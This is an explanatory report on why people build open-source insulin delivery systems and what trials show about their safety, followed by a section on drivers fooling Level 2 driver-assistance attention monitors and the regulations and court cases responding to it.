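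By then, users had begun to find other hardware. Erica Potter, an American parent, paid about $2,000 to import a pump and supplies from North Africa for her eight-year-old daughter, because no pump that worked with AndroidAPS was on sale in the United States. In April 2019, volunteers opened public testing of a version of Loop that worked with the Omnipod, a pump still under warranty. medwireNews reported that 90% of the 558 new Loop users in a later study had an Omnipod. Yet older Medtronic pumps were still in wide use six years after the recall, according to *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open-Source AID Systems* (Downs, 2025).

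### What users say about their reasons

Braune and colleagues ran the main survey of motives between November 2018 and March 2019. They analysed answers from 897 people in 35 countries, of whom 722 were adults with diabetes and 175 cared for a child with it. About 500 adults and 100 carers rated 14 possible reasons. The table shows how many felt each reason fully or largely applied to them.

| Reason for building a system | Adults with diabetes | Carers of children |
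|---|---|---|
| Better glucose control | 94% | 95% |
| Lower risk of acute complications | 87% | 96% |
| Less frequent interaction with devices | 81% | 86% |
| Better sleep for the person with diabetes | 72% | 80% |
| Better sleep for the carer, or for an adult's partner or family | 45% | 94% |
| No commercial system available in their country | 71% | 80% |
| Commercial systems did not suit their needs | 63% | 47% |
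| Cost of commercial systems | 33% | 31% |

Better sleep was a prominent reason among carers, many of whom had been getting up at night to check a child's glucose. Adults with diabetes also describe sleeping better. Boss had not had a good night's sleep in ten years before he began using OpenAPS. Jeremy Pettus, an endocrinologist, used to keep apple juice by the bed for night-time lows. After he started using Loop, his wife noticed that they had stopped buying it.

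Parents also worried about the school day. One reported that untrained teaching aides had twice given a child too much insulin. The parent saw the doses on Nightscout and had the child given sugar before their glucose fell dangerously low. Curiosity motivated 73% of adults with diabetes but fewer than half of carers. One adult built a system for a company hackathon, planned to wear it for 12 hours, but never stopped using it.

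Cost ranked low in the survey, but this is weak evidence because the survey left out people who could not afford the sensor and pump that open-source software requires. In a 2019 warning, the FDA named both cost and personal preference as reasons for using unauthorised systems, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA warns against DIY insulin systems, citing overdose report*.

The sample was unusual in other ways. Braune and colleagues recruited people through Facebook groups and Twitter hashtags that users of these systems followed, and only current users or their carers could take part, which excluded anyone who had stopped using a system. More than 80% had a university degree, about a quarter had a background in information technology, and nearly half lived in Germany. Lewis and other members of the movement were on the research team. Respondents had used their systems for ten months on average,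 so good results may have affected how they remembered their reasons for starting.

Other samples are similarly skewed. The 558 new Loop users were 91% White, and most were well educated and affluent. In Brazil, *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life* compared 62 AndroidAPS users with 309 people who did not use automated insulin delivery. About 76% of the adult AndroidAPS users had completed higher education, versus 50% of the comparison group.

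These biases matter less in a survey of motives than they would in a test of safety, since current users are the right people to ask why they use a homemade system. But their answers can't show how many people with the same sleepless nights tried one and stopped, or never considered it. A study that interviewed people before they started and followed those who quit would be much more informative.

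### Why people still use them

Several companies now sell automated systems, so the lack of a commercial product no longer explains most use of homemade systems in rich countries. Some people switched after trying a commercial system, and most of the 558 new Loop users had already used an automated system, usually a commercial one. One respondent to the Braune survey, who also had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), felt "helpless" after more than a year on the commercial 670G system because it could not adjust to irregular meals and activity.

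Meals remain the clearest difference between commercial and homemade systems. According to a review by Lal and colleagues, every commercial system still needs the user to enter meals for the best results, and young people in particular often fail to do so consistently. Programs based on the OpenAPS algorithm can respond to a meal the user hasn't entered by detecting the unexpected rise in glucose and giving a series of small insulin doses. As of January 2026, regulators had not cleared any commercial system for this use, though several manufacturers were testing one. Lewis and others close to the movement helped write the review, but its claim about approvals is easy to check. The gap may be narrowing, since MiniMed now advertises a meal detection function that helps correct rising glucose after eating.

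Commercial systems are still hard to get in some countries, which was the original reason people built their own. *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control*, a case report from January 2026, lists the leading commercial systems, none of which was approved or on sale in China. In Canada, where insurers cover only part of the cost of commercial systems, a clinic called BCDiabetes builds open-source systems for its patients. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) covers 143 children and teenagers who used them. A clinic did the technical work for these families, so "do-it-yourself" doesn't describe their systems well.

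Nobody knows how many people use open-source systems, since anyone can install the software without registering. Downs wrote in September 2025 of "tens of thousands" worldwide. O'Donnell and Quigley use the same phrase in one passage and "over 10,000" in another. OpenAPS's voluntary register had 3,262 entries in March 2024, which the project describes as a minimum. *Loop study at BCDiabetes* (2023), a manuscript from the Canadian clinic, cites a 2022 estimate of 30,000. Several years ago, medwireNews put the number of people who had used Loop, just one of the systems, at 9,000 or more, so the total is probably over 10,000, but the higher figures are guesses.

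Future growth depends partly on whether manufacturers leave their devices accessible. O'Donnell and Quigley report that companies are restricting access to sensor data, citing cybersecurity and privacy, and that volunteers may soon lack the time and money to work around stronger protections. Some volunteers who maintain the software have already burned out or left for industry jobs.

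## How safe the homemade insulin systems are, and how officials responded

Someone who gives up a homemade system still has to take insulin through injections, an ordinary pump or a commercial automated system, and people using each of these also suffer dangerously low blood sugar. The harm a modification does is therefore how much worse the user fares with it than they would have with the method they would otherwise have used.

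That alternative depends on when and where the user lives. When volunteers wrote Loop in 2015, nobody could buy an automated system, so the alternative was a pump and a sensor that the wearer had to coordinate. A well-insured American in 2026 can choose between several approved systems, which are much harder to improve on. In countries where none is on sale, the alternative is still a separate pump and sensor, so Loop can be a clear gain there even if it could be a needless risk for someone who can get an approved system.

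### The CREATE trial

The best evidence on the older comparison comes from CREATE, a New Zealand trial reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). Researchers randomly assigned 97 people, 48 aged 7 to 15 and 49 aged 16 to 70, to two groups for 24 weeks. The open-source group of 44 used a modified version of AndroidAPS, with the standard OpenAPS dosing algorithm, on a phone. The other 53 had a pump and a glucose sensor but adjusted the insulin themselves.

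The main measure was time in range, the share of the day in which glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). In the open-source group it rose from 61.2% at the start to 71.2% in the final two weeks, while in the control group it fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. After adjustment, the difference between the groups was 14 percentage points, which means people on the open-source system spent about 3 hours 21 minutes more in range each day. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, so even the low end is a large benefit.

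Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or diabetic ketoacidosis. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

Participants knew which treatment they had, and Dana Lewis, who co-created OpenAPS, was one of the researchers. Neither fact could easily produce a 14-point gap in sensor readings between randomly assigned groups. A more important limitation is that the trial used a pump not yet in production and had a research team's support. It tested the software but provides little evidence about whether people can safely assemble and configure a system at home.

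The control group then switched to the open-source system for another 24 weeks. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficacy and safety of an open-source automated insulin delivery system* that time in range among these 52 people rose from 54.5% to 67.4%. The 42 who had used the system from the start stayed at about 69%. Most participants changed to a different pump for this phase, which suggests that the benefit did not depend on a particular pump. Again, nobody had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis.

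### What a trial with no severe events can't rule out

A small trial can easily miss a rare danger, so finding no severe events doesn't show that a system is safe. Suppose severe lows occur independently at an average rate of r per person-year, where one person-year is one person using the system for a year. The chance of seeing none in N person-years is e^(−rN), which drops to 5% when rN is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). So if researchers see no events in N person-years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/N.

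In CREATE's first phase, 44 people used the open-source system for 24 weeks, or about 20 person-years. Dividing 3 by 20 gives 0.15, so the trial was compatible with up to 15 severe lows per 100 person-years. At that rate, an average user would have one about every seven years. The second phase added 94 people for 24 weeks and brought the total to about 63 person-years, which lowers the limit to about 5 per 100. (The real limit is slightly higher, because a few people withdrew early.)

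For comparison, *Two Years with a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, a study of the commercial Omnipod 5, recorded 2.04 severe lows per 100 person-years in its extension phase. If the open-source system had the same rate, there would still have been a 27% chance of no severe lows in CREATE's 63 person-years. At double the rate, the chance would have been about 8%. CREATE is therefore good evidence that the software isn't several times more dangerous than a commercial system, but it can't show whether the software is equally safe or twice as risky.

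Deaths are rarer, so they are even harder to rule out. Showing that a system causes fewer than one death per 1,000 person-years would require 3,000 person-years of use without a death, nearly 50 times the total in CREATE.

Very small trials offer almost no reassurance about severe events. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, discuss a trial in which 20 people used AndroidAPS for four weeks, with glucose results similar to those of commercial systems and no safety concerns. With only about 1.5 person-years of use, the trial could have recorded no severe lows even if the average user had two a year.

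The formula also assumes that everyone faces a similar risk, but a few people have most of the severe lows. A trial that recruits few of those people will probably look safe whatever the software does.

### Loop users at home

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new American users of Loop, aged 1 to 71, for six months. They had set up their own systems using the community's instructions. Participants shared their sensor data and answered a weekly message asking about severe low blood sugar and hospital stays. Only 53 of 547 had used an automated system before, so this study too mainly compares Loop with unautomated treatment.

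Average time in range rose from 67% to 73%, a mean gain of 6.6 percentage points, or about 1 hour 35 minutes a day. The gain was larger at night (66% to 76%) than during the day (67% to 72%). Time below 54 mg/dL, a dangerously low level, fell slightly from about six minutes a day for the typical user.

The overall gain was smaller than in CREATE, probably because these users started with better control. Lum and colleagues note that trials of various automated systems have found gains of about 10 points in people who start near 60%, and smaller gains in people who start higher. CREATE's open-source group, which started at 61% and gained 10 points, fits that pattern.

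The figures for severe low blood sugar are harder to interpret. Lum and colleagues counted an event only if the person was too impaired to treat themselves, was incoherent or combative, had a seizure, or lost consciousness. They confirmed 51 such events in 35 people, or 18.7 per 100 person-years, including five that involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. The researchers attributed one of the 51 to Loop, and that event involved neither. They confirmed no cases of ketoacidosis.

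In the three months before the study, the participants' rate of severe lows had been 181 per 100 person-years, almost ten times higher. Loop probably reduced severe lows, but surely not by that much. The earlier figure came from participants' memories, while the researchers checked each later event against the study's definition. Some people may also have started using Loop after a few unusually bad months and would have improved somewhat without it.

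On the other hand, the rate of 18.7 is about nine times that in the Omnipod study and far above CREATE's upper limit of 5. Lum and colleagues offer three explanations: weekly messages may have caught events that other studies missed, participants had no clinical oversight from the study, and they may have been at higher risk from the start. The last explanation is plausible because, before the study, 97 people had accounted for all 247 reported events, and people with a recent severe low were much more likely to have another. But without a control group, nobody can say how much of the rate comes from the users, how events were counted, or the software.

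The risk was also higher at first, with 27.3 events per 100 person-years in the first three months and, by implication, roughly 10 in the next three. New users may still have been learning to choose their settings, but the rate may also have fallen because those who had trouble stopped reporting.

The researchers excluded 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly always because those people had sent too little data. The excluded group could include people who tried Loop and gave up after a frightening night. Another 77 stopped sending Loop data during the study, and only 15 confirmed that they had quit. Staff of Tidepool, a nonprofit that was developing a commercial version of Loop, helped run the study. A stronger design would enrol people before they install Loop and keep asking them about severe lows after they stop using it.

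### Against commercial systems

The study by Hejla and colleagues of young people in British Columbia is more relevant to anyone who could have a commercial system instead. It compared the 143 users of clinic-built open-source systems with 55 users of a commercial system, the Tandem t:slim. Time in range did not differ significantly at any point over 18 months. The commercial group was 2 percentage points ahead at three months, but by 18 months the two groups were almost identical, at about 62%. One person in each group lost consciousness from severely low blood sugar, and nobody had ketoacidosis.

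Hejla and colleagues' data are too thin to support their firm conclusion that the open-source systems are "non-inferior". By 18 months only 30 open-source users and 33 commercial users had sensor data, and the confidence interval allowed a difference of about 6 percentage points in either direction, or nearly an hour and a half a day. Each group had only one episode of severe low blood sugar, too few to compare. The study also left out anyone who had used their system for less than six months, and researchers from the clinic that builds the open-source systems took part.

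Some smaller studies are less favourable. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* describes a six-month comparison of 30 homemade-system users with 38 commercial users. The homemade-system users spent 3.2% of the time below range and the commercial users 2.6%, a difference of about nine minutes a day. In another study, the share of time school-age children spent mildly low rose from 2.6% to 3.8% when they used AndroidAPS for six months. These are small effects in small groups, but they are a reason not to assume that results in adults carry over to children.

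Automated delivery also has risks unrelated to who wrote the software. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that seven of eight cases of ketoacidosis occurred in the groups using automated systems. Pumps carry only fast-acting insulin, so the body soon runs short if the tube under the skin blocks. The Omnipod researchers suspected that kind of failure in their only case. Lal and colleagues point out that open-source systems use the same pumps and sensors as commercial ones and share their hardware risks. Using an open-source system therefore adds this kind of risk for people who would otherwise have injected long-acting insulin, but not for those who would have worn a commercial pump.

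Insulin delivery without meal entry is harder to compare with commercial systems, which have lacked it. Lal and colleagues report preliminary results from CLOSE-IT, a trial of AndroidAPS in adults. After 12 weeks of entering meals, participants were randomly assigned to stop or continue for another 12 weeks. Those who stopped ended with 66% time in range, and those who continued with 69%. The adjusted difference was 2.2 points, or about half an hour a day, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse. But CLOSE-IT may understate the benefit to people who want this function. They often forget to enter meals, so their real alternative is a commercial system with missing meal entries.

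### The overdose behind the 2019 warning

On 17 May 2019, the FDA warned patients and clinicians against unauthorised diabetes devices. It cited one serious injury, an insulin overdose that needed medical attention.

Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) describes what happened. The patient wore an approved glucose sensor, but an unauthorised program converted its signal into glucose values, which went to an unauthorised automated dosing system. The values were repeatedly too high, so the dosing system gave too much insulin. The FDA could not tell whether the program had calculated the glucose wrongly or the dosing system had misread what it received.

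In its press release, the agency did not name either product or give the date, the dose or the patient's age. It also did not explain what limits the dosing system had or whether the user had changed them. It described the glucose monitoring system as "illegally marketed", so at least one of the two suspect parts seems to have been sold by a company rather than shared as free community software. Without the missing details, nobody outside the FDA can use the case to judge OpenAPS, Loop or AndroidAPS in particular.

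The case still shows a weakness in the design. Frequent recalculation corrects a single false reading, but if the readings stay falsely high, each new calculation repeats the mistake, and only the dose caps and the wearer can limit the excess insulin. Manufacturers of approved systems test a specific sensor with a specific controller to find such problems before anyone wears the system. The FDA's strongest point was that no one had thoroughly tested this combination.

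The main weakness of the FDA's May 2019 warning was that it didn't compare homemade systems with approved ones. People on approved systems also have severe low blood sugar, and one report, with no estimate of how many people use homemade systems, can't show which group has it more often. The FDA advised patients to use only devices it had reviewed. That is sensible for someone with a good approved option, but few people then had an approved system that automated their insulin.

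Later reports don't provide a rate either. Lal and colleagues write that acute complications and other adverse events have appeared in trials and in two official databases, MAUDE in the United States and EUDAMED in the European Union, "as with all" automated systems, but they give no numbers. Manufacturers must report serious injuries to the FDA, but nobody has to do so for software that volunteers give away. The agency asks patients and clinicians to report problems voluntarily. Someone reporting a pump problem might not mention which program was controlling the pump. The volunteers publish software faults and their fixes, which helps other users avoid the same bugs but doesn't show how many people were injured.

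### From warning users to supporting them

JDRF, a type 1 diabetes charity since renamed Breakthrough T1D, pressed for manufacturers to make mixed systems safe by adopting open protocols. These are shared rules that let one company's pump work with another's sensor or software. JDRF later described its goal as a world where people can "choose the pump, CGM [continuous glucose monitor], and algorithm that are best for them." It accepted both the FDA's complaint about untested combinations and users' complaint about closed systems. But its plan depended on manufacturers, who could decline to open their products.

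Clinicians were already seeing patients who used systems no regulator had approved. In 2021 an international group published a consensus statement in a Lancet journal. According to Lal and colleagues, the group affirmed that open-source systems were safe and effective, called for open discussion and shared decisions between clinicians and patients, and asked regulators to work with the open-source community. Lal and two of his co-authors led the statement, so this summary comes from its supporters. The statement appeared before CREATE's results, so the group had to rely largely on weaker studies of people who had chosen to use the systems.

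More mainstream bodies have since taken a similar position. Hejla and colleagues report that the American Diabetes Association and its European counterpart, the EASD, now advise clinicians to support patients who choose an open-source system. This is weaker than recommending the systems to everyone, and the evidence justifies it. The trial results are good enough that clinicians have little reason to turn these patients away, but the high rate of severe lows among new Loop users is a reason for someone to check their settings.

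Practical help is less certain. Companies run or sponsor much of the training clinicians receive on automated insulin delivery, and Lal and colleagues say this training doesn't cover open-source systems in enough detail. These systems also have no dedicated support line, and users who need help mostly ask other users online.

### Interchangeable parts

By the time of its warning, the FDA had already begun to create a legal route to mixed systems. It had traditionally authorised a sensor, a pump and a dosing algorithm as one package. Under the newer rules, as Tidepool explains them, a company can seek clearance for any of three kinds of component:

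- an integrated glucose monitor, accurate enough for software to use in dosing insulin
- an "alternate controller-enabled" pump, which can safely take commands from more than one controller
- an interoperable controller, the software that decides the dose

The FDA set out the regulatory route for interoperable sensors in 2018 and authorised the first interoperable pump in 2019, according to *A narrative commentary about interoperability in medical devices and data*. The May 2019 warning mentioned the new pump as a better way for patients to tailor their treatment. In December 2019 the FDA cleared the first interoperable controller, Tandem's Control-IQ, according to *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*.

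Under these rules, manufacturers can plan for users replacing the controller, and regulators can check the replacement. The rules only allow a controller that the FDA has cleared and that the pump's maker has agreed to work with.

### Tidepool Loop

Tidepool took Loop through this process and announced in January 2023 that the FDA had cleared its version, Tidepool Loop, for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over. It was the first cleared dosing app that began as a patients' project. Tidepool says the work included hundreds of code reviews and thousands of tests, as well as simulations and risk assessments. It also says that real-world evidence, including the study by Lum and colleagues, was a cornerstone of the clearance.

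That study enrolled its participants between January and August 2019, so some of them were starting an unauthorised system while the FDA was warning against such systems. Their data, which would not have existed if everyone had followed the warning, later helped persuade the agency to clear a version of the system. The clearance did not necessarily contradict the warning, because the FDA had objected that nobody had reviewed these products, and Tidepool then submitted one for review.

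Patients couldn't use Tidepool's app as soon as the FDA cleared it. Tidepool had not yet announced which devices it would launch with, according to JDRF's *FDA Authorizes Tidepool Loop, an Automated Insulin Dosing App*. As late as 2025, Tidepool stated on its website that the app was "not currently available for use". The algorithm instead reached patients inside twiist, an insulin pump system from Sequel Med Tech. The FDA cleared twiist in 2024, as Medical Device Network reported, and it went on sale in July 2025, about ten years after volunteers wrote the first version of Loop.

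Twiist keeps some of the freedom that users wanted. They can set a glucose target as low as 87 mg/dL (4.8 mmol/L), and according to diaTribe's *twiist*, the system has worked with a second brand of sensor since 2026. In October 2026, Bellini reported in *Diabetes Dialogue* that twiist had also been cleared for type 2 diabetes. Users still can't rewrite the algorithm or move it to another company's pump.

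Twiist also has few users so far. Diabettech's *A "twiist" of Fate* (2026), a post on a blog that follows the open-source community, cites estimates of 2,000 to 5,000 users at the end of 2025 and calls them speculative. Even 5,000 would be fewer than the roughly 9,000 people who may have been using the unofficial Loop by early 2020.

Sequel is adding a second algorithm, DBLG2, from the French company Diabeloop. Indian Pharma Post's *Diabeloop bags FDA nod for DBLG2* (2026) reported that the FDA cleared it as an interoperable controller in January 2026. The companies plan a full US launch in 2027. According to Diabettech, DBLG2 needs only the user's weight and usual daily insulin dose to get started, and it can manage glucose when the user doesn't enter a meal, which Tidepool Loop was not designed to do. If the launch goes ahead, twiist users will be able to choose between two FDA-cleared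 controllers for the same pump.

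## Deceiving the system that checks the driver's attention

A driver who deceives a car's attention check removes a safety limit without adding another, unlike most people who replace the controller on an insulin pump.

### Why the car needs someone watching

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets international rules for approving Level 2 driver assistance. According to its introduction, these systems handle common situations within set boundaries but may not recognise some conditions on the road. The driver has to deal with the rest. A car whose software could handle every situation it was likely to encounter would belong to a higher category, in which the driver may stop watching.

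Staying attentive is difficult because so little happens. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles on average. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month has a 74% chance (e^−0.3) of seeing no such mistake in the first three months, and would then probably conclude that the system is excellent. But the system would still make about one dangerous mistake a year, and a driver who slept through every trip would not be awake to correct it.

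Improving the system makes this worse in one respect, because drivers watch the road less as they trust the system more. The regulation warns that some may come to treat driver assistance as full automation. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council, reports that the Dutch Safety Board raised similar concerns in 2019 after a two-year investigation that included real crashes. It also cites a 2006 study of everyday driving, which found that looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

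### From the steering wheel to the eyes

Early monitors inferred the driver's condition from how the car moved. Volvo's, the first in a production car, used a forward-facing camera to detect drifting within the lane, according to *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* by TRL, a British transport research organisation. Many later systems looked for steering patterns typical of tiredness. These methods work poorly when the car steers itself, so Tesla and others checked for a hand on the wheel.

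A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. Fortune (2022) reported that NHTSA's investigation of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, found many cases in which drivers had their hands on the wheel as required but did nothing to avoid the collision. In the 16 crashes at the centre of the investigation, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, which left drivers who had not been watching no time to start.

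Cabin cameras come closer to measuring attention because they can follow the driver's head and eyes. Tesla began using one for this purpose in 2021. Rules published by the Council of the EU require distraction-warning systems to monitor the driver's gaze by day and night. However, UN Regulation 171 acknowledges that current monitors cannot directly detect a driver who is facing the road while thinking about something else.

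### Wheel weights and doll heads

In June 2018 NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling a steering wheel weight for Teslas marketed as a "nag reduction device". NHTSA (2018) objected that the product disabled an important safeguard and could endanger both customers and other road users. The agency had authority over the product because it regulates accessories as motor vehicle equipment. It gave the company ten days to certify that all US sales, marketing and distribution had ended. The order applied only to that seller and did not cover weights that drivers already owned.

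Some drivers deceive the camera that monitors them by showing it a fake face. In June 2026 several outlets, following a report in Wired, described miniature plastic heads that Chinese owners were placing in front of Tesla's cabin camera. InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* compares their size to a ping-pong ball. They cost $10 to $40, according to Carscoops' *A $10 Ronaldo Doll Head Is Fooling Tesla*, and some resemble famous footballers. Other owners reportedly showed the camera a video of a moving face.

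There is little evidence that the heads work. One Model 3 owner told Wired that he had used one on a road trip and driven for about 30 minutes without a distraction warning. But a driver who watched the road for half an hour should get no warning either. A proper test would have drivers on a closed track look away with and without a head in place.

Sellers call the doll heads "travel companions" and "dashboard decorations", according to Electrek's *Tesla's self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026). These labels make the heads harder to regulate than the 2018 weight, whose seller openly advertised its purpose. Because a figurine also has a harmless use as decoration, a regulator would have to show that the seller intended it to fool the camera.

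### Drivers who film themselves

Some owners no longer hide their inattention. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips of people sleeping, watching live television and working on a laptop while Full Self-Driving (FSD) is on. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system that requires supervision.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted, 17 of them posted in 2026, and 13 citations issued to drivers in California. By November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) had reported dozens of dangerous incidents in the United States and Canada.

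These numbers cannot show how common the behaviour is, since they include only people who were filmed or stopped by police. Some of the sleepers may also be pretending. Most importantly, a video of a sleeping driver doesn't show whether the car kept going because the driver fooled the monitor or because the monitor failed. *Tesla driver caught asleep at 100 km/h* (Lambert, July 2026) describes a driver in British Columbia who appeared to be asleep on a highway with two children in the car, and treats the case as a failure of Tesla's monitoring.

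It can be hard to tell deliberate deception from ordinary behavior, as with sunglasses. Popa lists them among the things owners use to defeat the camera, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, has asked federal regulators whether the camera still works when a driver wears them. Many drivers wear sunglasses simply to block the sun. If the camera can't monitor them, the manufacturer has a design problem even if nobody is trying to deceive the system.

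### Annoyance, overtrust, drink and showing off

The 2018 seller aimed its product at drivers who found the warnings annoying. On New Year's Eve 2022, a Twitter user responded to the same complaint by suggesting to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with a test version of FSD should be able to turn off the "steering nag". Musk agreed and promised that an update would come in January. The Intercept (2023) reported that NHTSA was investigating the exchange.

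Such a setting would have been an approved override, and the mileage threshold was a poor way to decide who should get it. Drivers with 10,000 miles have probably put up with more unnecessary warnings than other drivers, but they have also had more time to become complacent.

A driver who is annoyed by the warnings may still be watching the road, but one who trusts the driving system too much no longer sees a need to. An owner who told NBC that he sleeps while FSD is running explained, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." Less irritating warnings might satisfy the annoyed driver but would do little for the overly trusting one, who needs to believe that the car can still make a serious mistake.

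Drunk drivers are a separate problem because no warning can make them sober. Internet Info Agency (2026) describes a Chinese driver, Qiu, who chose not to hire someone to drive him home after drinking because he believed driver assistance would get him there safely. He fell asleep on an expressway, and the system stopped the car when he didn't respond.

A stricter monitor may make deceiving it more appealing to people who want to show off. One creator in Lambert's August article plays a video game all the way to his destination and boasts that he "beat the eye tracking camera". Fines might deter him, especially since he has provided the evidence himself, but a less intrusive monitor would not.

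These examples don't show which motive is most common. A survey of people who bought wheel weights or doll heads, like the German survey of factory operators, would be useful, especially if it also covered what they focused on afterwards.

### Wang, asleep in the passenger seat

AFP's *'Drivers responsible despite autonomous technology'* (2026) describes a man in Zhejiang, eastern China, who deceived his car's attention monitor with a device that imitated a hand gripping the wheel. The man, surnamed Wang, had been drinking when he switched on the car's Level 2 driver assistance. He then moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep.

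The car continued without Wang driving and stopped near his destination, where it blocked the road. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that passers-by found him asleep and called the police. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that there was no collision. In September 2025 a court convicted Wang of dangerous driving, sentenced him to one month and 15 days of detention, and fined him 4,000 yuan (about $580).

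In Wang's case, Chinese courts needed to settle whether turning on driver assistance after drinking affects the driver's guilt. He was drunk, but he wasn't in the driver's seat and the software was steering. On 13 February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published the case as guiding case 271, which lower courts are to consult in similar cases. Wei (2026), in *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!最高法首发指导性案例*, explains the rule that someone who activates driver assistance is still the driver and remains responsible for safety, even if they use a privately installed accessory to evade monitoring and leave the driver's seat. The court addressed the subject again in an Opinion in September 2026.

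Without the rule, a drunk driver could improve his legal position by abandoning the wheel. The rule is less clear about sober people who deceive the monitor. They remain legally responsible as drivers, but Wang's conviction was for driving drunk, so it doesn't establish the penalty for the deception alone.

Wang's drive could have ended worse, as a second Chinese case shows. Duan, a man from Jiangsu province, drove drunk onto a highway, turned on driver assistance and fell asleep. The car travelled more than 100 km before stopping in a traffic lane, which led to a rear-end collision that injured several people. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that Duan received the same detention and fine as Wang, and also had to pay compensation. The report mentions no device for deceiving the monitor. Because sentences also depend on other facts, such as how much the driver had drunk, the matching sentences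 don't show that courts consider using such a device as serious as causing injuries.

### Why crash records would miss a deceived monitor

Well-documented crashes in which investigators established that the driver had deceived the monitor are hard to find. Wang deceived a monitor but didn't crash. Duan's crash apparently involved no deception, and as far as anyone knows, neither did the crashes that NHTSA investigated, because the agency took those drivers to be complying with Tesla's hand check.

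Crash reports that mention no object used to deceive the system are weak evidence that deception is safe. A driver who survives a crash can remove a weight or a doll head before the police arrive, and has good reason to. If the object stays in the car, investigators may mistake it for an ornament or debris.

The car's own data may not reveal the deception. A monitor that registers a weight as a hand will record a hand, so the log will look the same as a compliant driver's. Investigators who relied on such logs could even count a deception as evidence that drivers crash even when they follow the rules. NHTSA has also acknowledged gaps in the crash data that Tesla's cars send back, according to The Verge (2024), so its investigation may have missed some crashes. TRL adds that fatigue and distraction are hard to identify as causes of any collision and that official figures almost certainly understate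 them.

A brief cabin recording from just before each crash would show in many cases whether the driver had deceived the system, but it would somewhat reduce privacy. Researchers could also search the logs for hand or gaze signals that are too steady to come from a person, then compare the crash rates of those cars with those of other cars on similar roads. The comparison would need care, because people who buy devices to fake these signals may also drive more dangerously in other ways.

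The harm from deceiving a monitor also depends on how well the monitor worked. Qiu's car stopped when he fell asleep, so a device that fooled its monitor would have removed protection. Duan's car carried a sleeping man for over 100 km, which takes at least 50 minutes at China's usual motorway limit of 120 km/h. If nobody had tampered with that car's monitor, a device that fooled it would have removed little protection.

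### What the new rules require

UN Regulation 171 came into force in September 2024. China has since adopted its own mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The standard will affect a large market, since 70% of new passenger cars in China now have combined steering and speed assistance, according to The Beijing News' *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The newspaper, citing the industry ministry, says the Chinese requirements for monitoring drivers are more detailed than the UN's.

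The 2025 consultation draft from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求*, has warning rules similar to those in the UN text. Both require the car to check the driver's hands and eyes, and both set a deadline for each warning when the driver looks away. The table adds up these deadlines for speeds above 10 km/h.

| Latest time after the driver looks away | UN Regulation 171 | Chinese draft, September 2025 |
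|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Stronger warning | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Instruction to take over steering | 13 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Car starts bringing itself to a stop | 18 seconds | 23 seconds |

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 500 metres in 18 seconds and 640 metres in 23. The draft requires simpler lane-keeping systems to warn the driver but not to stop the car, so the last row of the Chinese column applies only to the most capable class of system. Still, a car that met either timetable would not carry a sleeping driver for 100 km unless something had fooled the monitor. But the first warning can come after five seconds of distraction, although the study that ETSC cites found a raised risk after two.

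Both texts also provide for suspending the feature. Under the UN rules, if a driver's inattention makes the car begin an emergency stop more than once, the system must stay unavailable until the car is next started. The Chinese draft includes tests of whether the system locks out a driver who triggers three strong warnings within 30 minutes. Suspension may give drivers more reason to deceive the monitor, because losing the feature for the rest of a long trip is worse than hearing a chime.

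One provision lets a car wait ten seconds instead of five before asking for hands on the wheel if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. Attentive drivers therefore get fewer unnecessary warnings, which weakens the most understandable reason for deceiving the system.

### Whether the rules cover decoys

The driver-monitoring provisions in both texts do not explicitly require a monitor to tell a real hand or face from an imitation. But the UN regulation requires manufacturers to take "effective measures" against reasonably foreseeable misuse and unauthorised changes to hardware or software, and the Chinese draft has a similar clause on foreseeable misuse. Hanging an object in front of a camera arguably changes neither hardware nor software, so the misuse clauses matter more. Shops now sell doll heads for use in certain cars, so the manufacturers of those cars could hardly call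 this misuse unforeseeable.

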